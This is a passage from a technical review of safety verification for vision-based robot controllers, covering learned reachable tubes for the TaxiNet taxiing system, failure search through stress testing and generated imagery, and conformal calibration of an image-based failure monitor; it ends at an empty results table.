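- **Narrow gaps.** The network chose waypoints between a chair and a table, and between a stack of chairs and a wall, where the robot could not fit. It was also unreliable in narrow passages that were wide enough.
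- **A wall of a particular colour.** The network placed a waypoint inside one wall, as if the robot could drive through it. When the researchers recoloured that wall to match another one, the waypoint moved to the open floor.
- **A glass door.** The floor was visible through the glass, and the robot drove into it.

The recolouring test is weaker than the runway masking test because it shows only a better waypoint, not a complete safe run. In both studies, the computation found the dangerous states automatically, but people had to look through the images to identify the causes.

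### Time of day and cloud as inputs to a network

A grid becomes impractical as variables are added. At 101 points per variable, TaxiNet's three variables require about a million images, and a fourth would raise that to 104 million. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions.

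In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore replaced the grid with a neural network, using DeepReach, a method that Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021. The network takes the state x, the environment parameter d and the time t, and outputs an estimate V_θ of the value. It needs no examples of correct values, because training checks directly how badly the estimate violates the equation:

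loss = | min { ∂V_θ/∂t + ∇V_θ · f(x, π̂(x, d)), l(x) − V_θ } | + λ | V_θ(x, d, T) − l(x) |

The first part is the error in the variational inequality at a sampled point. The simulator supplies the command π̂(x, d), and automatic differentiation supplies the rates of change of V_θ. The second part is the error at the horizon, where the value must equal the signed distance, and λ sets the weight of this second part. The equation has no term for change in d because the environment stays fixed during each run. In effect, the network solves a separate equation for each environment while reusing what the solutions have in common.

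The paper omits the absolute value from the first part of the loss and defines the tube by the value at T rather than at 0. These are probably notation errors, because as written, training could lower the loss without limit and the tube would be just the failure set.

For TaxiNet, the environment parameter covered all six combinations of three times of day and two cloud conditions. The researchers trained a network with three layers of 512 neurons on about a million samples. The whole process took about 15 hours, including 2 hours of training, compared with about 19 hours for a grid covering the same conditions. They expect this modest saving to grow for robots with more state variables.

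The learned tubes showed the same side-marking failure and lopsidedness as the grid. They also showed that cloud made little difference. TaxiNet shrinks and averages each image before using it, which removes most of the change in colour. The aircraft's own shadow, which fell across the runway in the evening, also made little difference.

The researchers also tried to train one network for all five runways, but training was unstable. They attribute this to how different the runways look, so they trained a separate network for each. This is a serious limit for a robot that will work in new places. A runway has the same markings in the same positions in the morning and evening, but two airports may have almost nothing in common that would help a network predict one tube from the other.

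### How errors in the tube become wrong labels

A moving robot can't rely on looking up its state in the tube, because TaxiNet estimates position from the same camera image that may be causing the error. Paudel and Borquez point out that if a safety filter uses an estimated state, the robot may already be in the tube by the time the filter reacts. They include the estimate's uncertainty in the state, which nearly eliminated collisions in their simulations. But their guarantee assumes that the estimation error follows a normal distribution with a known spread, and an error caused by a stripe that looks like the centreline is unlikely to fit this assumption.

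Chakraborty and colleagues instead use the tube to label images for training a monitor. They sample a state and an environment, render the image, and label it unsafe if the network's value is zero or less. No one has to label images by hand, but an error that changes the value's sign also changes the label.

Suppose the true value at some state is −0.1 m and the network outputs +0.1 m. The aircraft will leave the runway from there, but the image is labeled "safe", so a monitor that learns its labels perfectly won't raise an alarm. If the test labels come from the same tube, this miss won't lower the monitor's measured recall. An error in the other direction trains the monitor to raise a false alarm.

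If the computed value is always within 0.2 m of the true value, only states with a true value within 0.2 m of zero can be mislabeled. These states lie along the tube's boundary, where Chakraborty and colleagues found most of their monitor's mistakes, so some of those mistakes may be in the labels rather than the monitor.

In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur on a problem with a known solution, in which one aircraft tries to collide with another. The same problem can be written with three state variables or with six. DeepReach's loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. ConDR, their modified version of DeepReach, penalises values that could be too high more heavily, so its errors mostly make safe states look unsafe.

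| Version of the problem | Method | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables | DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% |
| Three variables | ConDR | 0.09% | 0.71% |
| Six variables | DeepReach | 1.23% | 0.32% |
| Six variables | ConDR | 0.06% | 0.65% |

These rates are low, but they don't transfer directly to TaxiNet. TaxiNet's tube is probably harder to learn because its commands come from an image network and can change abruptly from one state to the next, whereas the two-aircraft problem has simple equations of motion.

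Even a low error rate can matter, because a safety filter acts at the boundary, where the errors are. In the three-variable problem, Givens and colleagues started runs from states known to be safe, with the other aircraft in direct pursuit. About 18 percent of the runs ended in a collision without a filter, 4.6 percent with a DeepReach filter and none with a ConDR filter. The two filters intervened about equally often. The filters also take their evasive steering from the learned value function, so wrong labels can't explain the whole difference.

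The labels may also depend on how the network was trained. *Contract2Reach* (2026) tested a newer variant of DeepReach on a simulated drone, with the strength of the drone's controller as an extra input to the network. The boundary moved noticeably when only the learning rate changed, and at one controller setting, the networks trained with most of the learning rates missed a thin safe region entirely. For a vision-based controller, there is usually no exact solution to show which boundary is right.

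### Checking a learned tube

One check is to simulate runs from states that the tube classifies as safe and count how many fail. Lin and Bansal show how to turn this count into a bound. If k out of N random runs fail, choose an ε that satisfies

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summing over i from 0 to k

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true share of unsafe states is ε. When that chance is at most β, the true share is no more than ε with confidence at least 1 − β. The bound holds regardless of how the tube was computed.

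For TaxiNet, 6,905 runs without a failure would show, with 99.9 percent confidence, that at most 0.1 percent of the states classified as safe are unsafe. At 6 seconds each, the runs would take 11.5 hours, somewhat less time than computing the tube takes. If five of the runs failed, the bound would rise to about 0.24 percent.

This check would be worthwhile because, if the tube had missed the side-marking failure, which occurred in about one in 145 random simulation runs, the test would probably have exposed it dozens of times. But the bound is an average over the sampled states, so a failure that affects only 0.05 percent of them could go unnoticed, even if it happens every time the aircraft passes a particular sign. The bound also holds only for the simulator and environments the runs came from.

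Lin and Bansal also use the simulated outcomes to correct the network. They retrain it on the smallest distance to failure in each run and give more weight to errors that make a state look safer than it is. In a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, a sizeable region met their target of 99.99 percent safe states after retraining, whereas none had before.

Givens and colleagues offer a check that takes less computation and needs no complete runs. They measure how badly the network violates the variational inequality at 200,000 random points, then compensate by raising the threshold for calling a state safe. For a vision-based controller, each point would need only one image, so the check would take about 1.3 hours at the speed of the TaxiNet grid. However, the theorem behind the correction requires a limit on the violation over the whole space, and a random sample can only support a limit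 over most of it.

A formal proof can cover every point. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver that either finds a point where the network violates the equation by more than a chosen amount or proves that there is none. Any point it finds is used in further training. The worked example has two state variables and a network with 16 neurons, and the tightest bound took about an hour and a half to prove. The solver also needs a formula for the dynamics, which doesn't exist when the controller relies on a camera.

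*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) gets around the missing formula by learning the closed-loop dynamics from samples. A proof about the learned dynamics is then possible, but it describes the robot only as well as those dynamics match the real ones.

### What the simulator has to get right

None of these checks can detect a mistake in the simulator. TaxiNet's network was trained on X-Plane images, so it may make errors on real tarmac that it never makes in X-Plane. The images that cause those errors would be missing from the unsafe set or mislabeled.

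The equations of motion must also be accurate, but a safety margin can compensate for some error. Givens and colleagues prove that if the network satisfies its equation with a margin of ε, the tube still contains every truly unsafe state when the Hamiltonian is wrong by up to ε. In their tests, collision rates stayed steady until the error in the aircraft's speeds roughly reached the margin, then rose.

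The same argument applies to errors in the steering command, but a margin large enough for serious vision errors could make much of the runway count as unsafe. In the earlier example of an aircraft 9 m from the centreline and pointing 10 degrees outwards, an 8 m vision error changed the turn rate by about 0.1 rad/s. Each extra radian of heading there uses up about 4.4 m of runway, so the margin would have to be about 0.44 m/s. Over ten seconds, that margin could lower the computed value by up to 4.4 m, on a runway with only 10 m on each side.

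Lin and colleagues avoid rendering an image for each state, because their method needs only bounds on the vision errors. On a grid the same size as Chakraborty and Bansal's, solving for the worst pattern of errors takes 2 seconds or less. An aircraft starting on the centreline stayed safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68 percent of the errors on test images. (Their steering law uses −0.013 per metre, which is −0.74 degrees converted to radians. This supports the reading of the original law in degrees.)

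Because the bounds are the same everywhere, the tube can't show that one marking at 110 m causes the problem, and it doesn't identify which images are unsafe. The remaining 0.32 percent of errors could also be the ones that matter most. The test images also come from X-Plane, so the bounds still depend on the simulator.

Another approach replaces the camera with a network that generates an image from the state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains this network to reproduce the details that affect the controller's commands. In four tests, the resulting reachable tubes were 2 to 637 times smaller than those from an older image generator. The tubes contain every path the system can take when the controller receives generated images, but not necessarily every path it can take with a real camera.

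Finally, the method covers only the environment parameters on the designer's list. Adding a runway to TaxiNet's analysis means modelling it, rendering new images and training another network. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports a safety filter for racing cars that takes more than 16,000 sensor values directly as input. It worked on tracks outside its training data and on a physical model car. This result is encouraging, but a new race track is probably a smaller change than a new airport with unfamiliar paint.

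## Finding failures in environments that were not modelled

The unsafe input set covers only sampled environments, so the choice of samples is as much a part of the specification as the failure set is.

### Random runs

The simplest search starts the robot from random states in random conditions and waits for failures. When Chakraborty and Bansal tried this on TaxiNet, they needed 145 simulated runs on average to see the side-marking failure once, which puts its chance p at about 1/145 per run. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

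1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one failure is only 63 percent after 145 runs and reaches 95 percent after 433. Those 433 runs would take about 43 minutes, so random search is a quick way to find one example of a failure this common.

The same formula limits what can be concluded from runs without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the simplest case of the bound that Lin and Bansal use to check learned tubes. The 400 good runs that Julian and colleagues recorded therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above 0.75 percent. A failure as common as the side marking would have about a 6 percent chance of not appearing in 400 runs.

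Such a bound does not cover conditions outside the sample, and different studies sample quite different conditions. Julian and colleagues ran their simulations between 9 am and 3 pm and started the aircraft within 5 m of the centreline. The tests in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* covered 6 am to 6 pm, added rain, and started the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1 percent of about 4,000 random runs. The two groups tested different networks, so sampling can't explain the whole difference in their results. But early morning, which Julian and colleagues did not simulate, was one of the worst periods.

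The number of trials depends on the question being tested. If a tester wants to know how the controller handles unfamiliar runways, 400 runs on one runway are closer to one trial than to 400, because every run has the same painted markings. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of airports cause failures, the tester would need to test 59 randomly chosen airports and find no failures.

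### Searching for failures on purpose

Random search wastes most of its runs on conditions the robot handles well. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that concentrate on dangerous conditions. Some search for any failure, some search for the most likely failure, and some estimate how often failures occur.

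Importance sampling estimates how often failures occur. It draws conditions from a distribution q that favours danger, instead of the realistic distribution p, and then corrects for having done so:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ contains the conditions of run i, and fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p/q gives less weight to conditions that the tester sampled more often than they would really occur.

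Suppose, to simplify, that the side marking causes a failure from every start inside one small patch of states and from nowhere else, and that 1/145 of realistic starts are in the patch. If a tester starts half of all runs in the patch, each failure gets a weight of (1/145)/(1/2), or about 0.014. About 50 of 100 runs then fail, and the estimated failure rate is about 1/145, which matches the true rate. With 100 runs, the typical error is 10 percent of the true rate. Plain random sampling would need 14,400 runs to be as accurate.

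The tester doesn't know where the patch is. The cross-entropy method, one of those in the survey, searches for it by simulating a batch of runs, picking out those that came closest to failure, shifting q towards their conditions and repeating. If the first batch contains near misses of one kind but not another, q moves towards the first kind and the second may drop out of the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes a similar weakness in searches for individual failures, which tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest unexplored.

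Adaptive stress testing, which Julian and colleagues used to push the aircraft off the taxiway, searches for the most likely failure. At every step, a reinforcement learning algorithm chooses a disturbance a and receives a reward of log p(a), which is lower for less likely disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the algorithm receives a large penalty that grows with the remaining distance to failure. The log probabilities of the disturbances add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the most likely sequence that ends in failure receives the highest total reward.

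Searching over all 128 pixels at every step would have been infeasible, so Julian and colleagues reduced the choice to one number, the largest change allowed to any pixel. They then used a verification tool to compute the pattern within that limit that altered the steering most. With a limit of 3.5 percent of the brightness range, the computed patterns took the aircraft off the taxiway. Using the most damaging of 5,000 random patterns at each step never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the centreline.

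The search also showed that the aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway when it crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes, but stayed on the taxiway when it crossed elsewhere. A designer could use this to decide what to sample next, for example centrelines with worn or missing dashes.

But "most likely" depends on the p that the testers chose. In this experiment, p made small changes in brightness more likely than large ones. A reflective puddle would cause large changes in many pixels, so p would give it a probability near zero, even at an airport where puddles are common. Julian and colleagues left puddles and skid marks to future work.

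### Features that nobody listed

These searches can only vary the conditions listed in x. A feature missing from x has no p or q, so a more sophisticated search won't find it.

A simulator can include some features that the designer didn't list. The parameters in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* were the aircraft's starting position and heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. None of them described a crossing between two runways, but the simulated airport had one about 1,450 m along the runway. TaxiNet veered off where the other runway interrupted the centreline and edge markings. The testers found this because they sampled starting points along 2,000 m of runway, and they would have missed it if they had stopped at 1,000 m.

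The testers found a problem with the aircraft's own shadow in much the same way. TaxiNet's performance varied erratically on clear afternoons, when the shadow moved across the image. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. Nobody had listed the shadow, but the simulator drew it correctly from the time of day and the clouds.

Other features may be missing from both the list and the simulator. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated patterns, such as the stripes of a fence, can cause systems that estimate depth from two side-by-side cameras to misjudge an object's distance. The researchers found the problem in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, and Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, notes that it can happen without an attacker. A designer who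 has listed the weather, the lighting and the positions of obstacles would have little reason to add the spacing of fence posts.

Rampazzi's team changed the depth estimation instead of training it on more patterns. If that works, it should also help with patterns nobody has sampled, but the team could make the change only because somebody had already discovered the weakness.

### Editing real images

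One way to test a new feature without building it in a simulator is to add it to a real image. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, use this to predict how often a robot arm will manage to pick up objects in conditions it hasn't yet faced. Their method, RoboART, works as follows:

1. The testers choose factors that might cause trouble. In the experiments there were twelve: three colours of lighting, three colours of table covering, four objects that partly hid others, a person close to the table, and a change in the table's height.
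2. An image generator edits pictures that the robot's cameras recorded at the start of ordinary runs. The testers describe each change in words, for instance asking for a black bin at the edge of the mat.
3. The generator produces four versions of each picture. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, compares them with the original and picks the best one. If none shows the change properly, it rejects them all.
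4. The controller processes each edited image, and RoboART measures how far the controller's internal representation is from those of ordinary images.
5. If the distance exceeds a threshold, RoboART counts the image as an anomaly. The share of anomalies is the predicted failure rate.

The distance in step 4 is an anomaly score. If φ(I) is the list of numbers that represents image I inside the controller, then

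score(I) = average of 1 − cos(φ(I), φ(Iⱼ)) over the k most similar ordinary images Iⱼ

where cos is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction, and k was 5 or 10. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to limit how often an error occurs on similar new data. The controllers succeeded in about 65 percent of ordinary trials, so the threshold is set to flag about 35 percent of ordinary images. If 80 out of 100 edited images for some factor then exceed it, the predicted success rate is 20 percent.

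Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, with two different controllers and at least 20 trials for each factor. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. They describe the larger gap as roughly what chance would produce in 20 trials. That seems generous, because with 20 trials and 100 edited images per factor, chance would produce an average gap of at most about 10 points. The first result is therefore about as good as the test could show, and the second is noticeably worse.

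The predictions were still useful. RoboART correctly predicted that raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres would hurt performance more than having a person stand near it, though most people would probably guess the opposite. The new table height cut success from about 65 to 10 percent, while the person made little difference. The team then collected about an hour of new training data for each of the three conditions where RoboART predicted the worst performance. Retraining raised success two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and also raised it under other lighting and background colours for which the team had collected no data.

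RoboART has a serious gap for specifying unsafe inputs, though, because its predicted failure rate for a condition can be right even if it flags the wrong images. Its threshold matches the share of ordinary images flagged to the share of ordinary runs that fail, but nothing ensures that the flagged images come from the failed runs. RoboART can therefore help a designer choose which conditions to sample, but the images still need labels from another source.

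The edits are also imperfect. When the generator changes the lighting, it doesn't move the shadows, and a shadow caused the problem on the runway. The generator edits the two cameras' pictures separately, so they may show different versions of an added object. Image edits also can't test changes that a camera can't record, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Somebody still has to list the factors at the start, although describing one in a sentence takes much less work than adding a model to a simulator.

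### Whole runs in generated video

RoboART uses only the first image of each run, so it can't show how one bad command leads to the next. A video world model can show this without a real robot. It is a network that takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates the images that should follow. The controller then reacts to those images, and the loop repeats.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) combined this with image editing. The team edited the first picture of a scene, generated matching views for the robot's other cameras and let the controller run for eight seconds of video. People then judged whether it had succeeded. To check the results, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, including some in physical copies of the edited scenes.

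The video model accurately ranked eight versions of the controller in ordinary scenes. For the best version, it also correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt performance more than a new background, and that a new background would hurt it more than clutter. When asked to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot in the video reached for a more familiar object, a banana, which suggests why unfamiliar objects hurt performance.

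The team also looked for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a block quickly and touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The robot did the same things when the team recreated the scenes with props. This is strong evidence that the method can find real hazards, but a few confirmed examples don't show how many hazards it misses or falsely reports.

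Later systems have improved the ranking. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) replaces the human judges with a vision-language model and reports a correlation of 0.989 with real-world evaluations. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) also finds video world models useful for comparing controllers, though their predicted success rates don't always match the real ones.

A good ranking is enough for choosing a controller but not for labelling images. Choromanski and colleagues' model predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. For example, three controllers might succeed in 80, 60 and 40 percent of real runs but in only 50, 35 and 20 percent of generated ones. The ranking is perfect and the correlation is 1, yet at least 30 percent of the best controller's generated runs fail where the real run would have succeeded. A monitor trained on image labels from these runs would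 learn to raise many false alarms.

The generated videos also sometimes contain outright errors, such as an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles another. They are short as well, at eight seconds, which is less than the horizon used for TaxiNet.

### Learning from recorded failures

Deployed robots encounter features of their environment that nobody anticipated, and sometimes they record what went wrong. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) sorts such recordings into named types of failure without using predefined categories.

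Their method first shortens each recording. It works backwards and forwards from the moment of failure, keeping a frame only if it differs enough from the last one kept. A vision-language model then explains what probably caused the failure. A language model groups the explanations into types, each with a name, a description and some keywords. Because the grouping depends on how the request is worded, the method repeats it with several wordings and merges the results. It then assigns each recording to one or more types and sets aside those that fit none. These recordings may be the most interesting, since they could contain failures of a kind nobody has seen before.

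The team applied this method to an office robot in the same simulated Stanford building that Chakraborty and Bansal had studied. The types of failure it found included glass doors, featureless walls and gaps too narrow for the robot, all of which Chakraborty and Bansal had identified by looking through images. This is a good check on the method, because these failures were already known and the system hadn't been given them. It is weaker evidence about unknown environments, since the recordings came from a simulator and a building that researchers had already examined. The driving recordings were real, but humans were driving.

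The names helped a monitor detect failures in a different building, although it was still far from reliable. Gupta and colleagues gave them to a vision-language model that monitored new runs for danger, and measured its F1 score, which is high only if the monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. In the different building, it scored 50 percent with the names and 40.5 percent without them. A classifier trained on labelled collisions scored 22.4 percent there, compared with 78.8 percent in the building its training data came from.

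The known failure types also helped in choosing where to collect more training data. After retraining on 40,000 extra samples from places that resembled them, the robot failed in 18 percent of runs, down from 46 percent. Retraining on the same number of samples spread evenly through the building lowered the rate only to 34 percent.

The explanations may be wrong. On videos of a robot failing at kitchen tasks, the model's explanation matched an expert's in 76 percent of simulated cases but only 57 percent of real ones, as judged by another language model. A plausible but wrong explanation could lead a designer to collect pictures of the wrong thing. Masking or recolouring the suspected feature and rerunning the simulation, as Chakraborty and Bansal did, would be a sensible check.

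The bigger limitation is that logs only contain failures that have already happened. As with random search, it takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of recording a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, but these runs use real robots. A fleet of delivery robots could complete that many runs fairly quickly, but this isn't feasible for an experimental aircraft.

### Whether synthetic weather behaves like real weather

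Testing with simulators, edited images or generated video relies on the assumption that a controller will react to a synthetic condition as it would to the real one. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper tested a similar assumption in *Failure or Drift?* (August 2026). They studied systems that estimate a camera's path from its images, a task similar to TaxiNet's estimation of the aircraft's position.

One study compared two learned systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, on 115 altered versions of one recorded drive. Some alterations changed the picture without regard to the scene, for example by adding blur or raising the brightness. Others used the scene's geometry, so that distant objects faded more in fog. DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 comparisons with the simple alterations, but DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 with the geometric ones. Someone choosing between the systems using only the simple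 alterations would probably have picked DPVO.

To see which result held up, the researchers used real drives in rain, in winter and in the evening. The synthetic versions in this comparison combined rain, fog or brightness with a change in contrast:

| Condition | More accurate on synthetic images | More accurate on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | DROID-SLAM, by 17.96 m | DROID-SLAM, by 16.40 m |
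| Winter (synthetic fog) | DROID-SLAM, by 2.27 m | DROID-SLAM, by 5.15 m |
| Evening (synthetic brightness) | DROID-SLAM, by 5.51 m | DPVO, by 10.85 m |

The winner was right for rain and fog but wrong for the brightness change. A uniform change in brightness does not reproduce the headlights, uneven light, camera noise and automatic exposure that real evenings also involve.

Two out of three is weak evidence, however, because choosing between the two systems at random would get at least two of the three winners right half the time. The real drives also followed different routes from the synthetic one, so the close match in the rain figures may be partly luck. The evening result is more informative, because one clear failure is enough to show that a plausible synthetic condition can mislead.

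More extreme weather isn't always harder either. As the synthetic rain went from its mildest to its heaviest setting, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 m. A designer therefore can't sample only the heaviest rain and assume lighter rain will be safe.

Checking that synthetic weather looks realistic doesn't establish how well a system will perform in real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, adjusts artificial rain and snow until certain image statistics match those of real photographs, but notes that this doesn't test whether the same systems would do well in real weather. The choice of weather can considerably change how models compare. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark of driving models, synthetic snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models and moved one model from seventh place to second.

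Thomas and colleagues suggest using simple alterations for a broad first search, geometric ones to study particular causes, and real recordings as the final check. For a monitor, the most useful real recordings would show whether the controller gives the same commands in real and synthetic rain, because the tube depends on those commands, not on how realistic the images look.

The learned systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, also gave no obvious sign of trouble when conditions were bad. They returned a path every time, often with errors of more than 100 m. ORB-SLAM2, an older system with hand-designed features, returned no usable path in 39 of 101 attempts on altered images. A robot could treat a missing path as a signal to switch to another sensor.

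## Training a monitor on labelled failure images

The tube can label images in a simulator, but a taxiing aircraft has only its camera image, and it may be on a runway that nobody has modelled. So in 2023, Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the tube's label from the image alone. They expected images leading to failure on known runways to share features, such as a bright side marking, that the classifier could recognise on an unknown runway. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues added a calibrated threshold and a second fallback.

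### From the tube to a classifier

To build the training set, the researchers sampled states and environments at random, rendered the images and labelled them with the tube. The 2023 version used three runways at 9 am and 9 pm, in clear and overcast weather. Each of these 12 conditions had its own tube, computed on a grid, and 20,000 sampled states, which gave 240,000 images in total. The 2024 version used the same number of images but took the labels from DeepReach tubes. Automatic labelling helps a great deal at this scale. Mao and colleagues, whose safety predictor also learns from labelled images, had to label more than 10,000 for one small car, which they list as a limitation.

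The classifier is EfficientNet-B0, a compact image-recognition network that comes already trained on other pictures. The researchers replaced its last layer so that it outputs σ(I), the estimated probability that image I is unsafe, and trained it further on their own images. This took 30 passes through the data and about an hour and a half on one graphics card. Training minimises the cross-entropy, where the label Y is 1 for an unsafe image and 0 for a safe one:

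loss = −Y log σ(I) − (1 − Y) log(1 − σ(I))

For an unsafe image, the loss is about 0.1 if σ is 0.9 and 4.6 if σ is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The loss is also 4.6 for a safe image rated 99 percent likely to be unsafe. Because the loss is the same for both kinds of mistake, any preference for false alarms over missed failures has to come from the threshold.

The monitor receives a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, whereas TaxiNet shrinks and averages its images before using them. The monitor therefore receives details that TaxiNet discards, and it has to learn from the labels which details in the image affect the steering.

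Labels can also come from recorded runs. SAFE is a failure detector for robot policies that take images and a written instruction and output actions. It learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, and at every time step it uses the policy's internal signals to predict whether the run will fail. This method needs neither a tube nor equations of motion, but each label requires a complete run, and states that no run visited get no label. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE, changing only the training and calibration data to try to make the detector more robust.

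### Calibrating on unsafe images only

Conformal prediction sets the monitor's threshold from held-out data. A fixed threshold of 0.5 may be unsuitable because the network's σ may not match the true chance of danger, and designers usually care more about missed failures than about false alarms.

Conformal prediction, in its standard form, gives each new example a set of plausible labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the method step by step. The probability is an average over all examples, which is a problem for a monitor. If only 5 percent of images are unsafe, the sets could omit the true label for every unsafe image and still contain it for 95 percent of images overall.

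In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) found a milder version of this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a target of 90 percent, the prediction sets contained the right label for 89.8 percent of photographs overall, but only 50.8 percent of those showing a water jug.

Class-conditional conformal prediction calibrates each class separately. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, notes that this gives control over the equivalents of the false positive and false negative rates. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used it for robot warning systems, with a threshold based on unsafe situations alone. Chakraborty and colleagues' version for TaxiNet works like this:

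1. Take images that the classifier has not trained on, and keep only the n unsafe ones.
2. Give each a score s = 1 − σ(I), which is high when the classifier wrongly considers the image safe.
3. Sort the scores and let q̂ be the k-th smallest, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the miss rate the designer will accept.
4. In operation, raise the alarm when 1 − σ(I) ≤ q̂, which is the same as σ(I) ≥ 1 − q̂.

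Suppose there are 199 unsafe calibration images and the acceptable miss rate is 5 percent. Then k = 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest score is 0.92, the monitor raises the alarm for every image with σ of at least 0.08. It flags 190 of the 199 calibration images and misses nine.

If a new unsafe image is exchangeable with the 199 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any of 200 positions: below the smallest old score, between two adjacent ones, or above the largest. The monitor misses the image only if the new score is above the 190th old score, which covers 10 of the 200 positions, or 5 percent. Recall is therefore 95 percent.

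This argument holds however poor the classifier is. A classifier that output random scores would also get 95 percent recall, but its monitor would flag about 95 percent of safe images too. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, because the calibration uses no safe images. A designer could calibrate a second threshold on safe images, and some images would then count as both plausibly safe and plausibly unsafe. A cautious monitor would still have to flag them, so the second threshold would show which alarms are doubtful without removing any.

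*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calibration inside a planner. It trains a classifier on rendered images that a simulator has labelled, and sets the threshold using only the images that violate a constraint. The labels record whether the constraint is violated in the image itself, not whether a failure will follow. A learned model predicts where each plan leads, and the planner keeps the predicted states out of the region that the classifier flags. This removes the need for a tube, but only because the robot can choose another plan, which TaxiNet's fixed steering does not allow.

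### How many unsafe images are enough

For a miss rate of α, the calibration set needs at least 1/α − 1 unsafe images, which is 19 for a miss rate of 5 percent and 199 for 0.5 percent. With fewer, no score qualifies as the threshold, and the monitor has to flag everything. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 unsafe examples were enough to keep false alarms low in their tests at a 5 percent miss rate. Needing so few examples is useful for robots whose failures are expensive to collect.

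However, the 5 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. Ding and colleagues explain that recall for one particular set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution if no two scores are equal. With 199 images this is Beta(190, 10), which has a mean of 95 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. About one calibration set in ten would give the monitor a recall below 93 percent.

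Recall is much less reliable with small sets. With 19 images, it falls below 95 percent for 38 percent of the possible sets. A designer who wants to be 95 percent confident of at least 95 percent recall needs 59 unsafe images and a threshold low enough to flag them all. The spread in recall across sets shrinks with the square root of the number of images, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows, so four times as many images halve it.

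The TaxiNet simulator can generate as many images as needed, and Chakraborty and colleagues used 40,000 for calibration. If a quarter of those were unsafe, chance would move recall by less than 0.1 percentage points from their target of 99.5 percent.

Wrong labels may be more of a problem. With 10,000 images labelled unsafe and a target miss rate of 0.5 percent, the monitor can miss at most 50. Suppose 100 of those images are actually safe but were mislabelled by the tube, and the classifier correctly gives them all a very low σ. The threshold then has to drop until the monitor flags at least 50 of them, and it will also flag every other safe image that scores as high. A stricter target makes the threshold depend on fewer of the lowest-scoring images labelled unsafe in the calibration set.

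A threshold of 0.5 already gave an expected recall of 98.25 percent on images like those in the calibration set. To reach 99.5 percent, the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.019 (q̂ = 0.981), so the monitor raises the alarm for any image that the classifier rates at least 1.9 percent likely to be unsafe.

### Results on five runways

The 120,000 test images were set in the evening, a time of day that the training data did not include. They came from the three training runways (KMWH, KATL and PAEI) and two others, KEWR (Newark) and KSFO (San Francisco). In each table cell, the first figure is for the threshold of 0.5 and the second is for the calibrated threshold.

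| Runway | Recall, clear (%) | Recall, overcast (%) | Accuracy, clear (%) | Accuracy, overcast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
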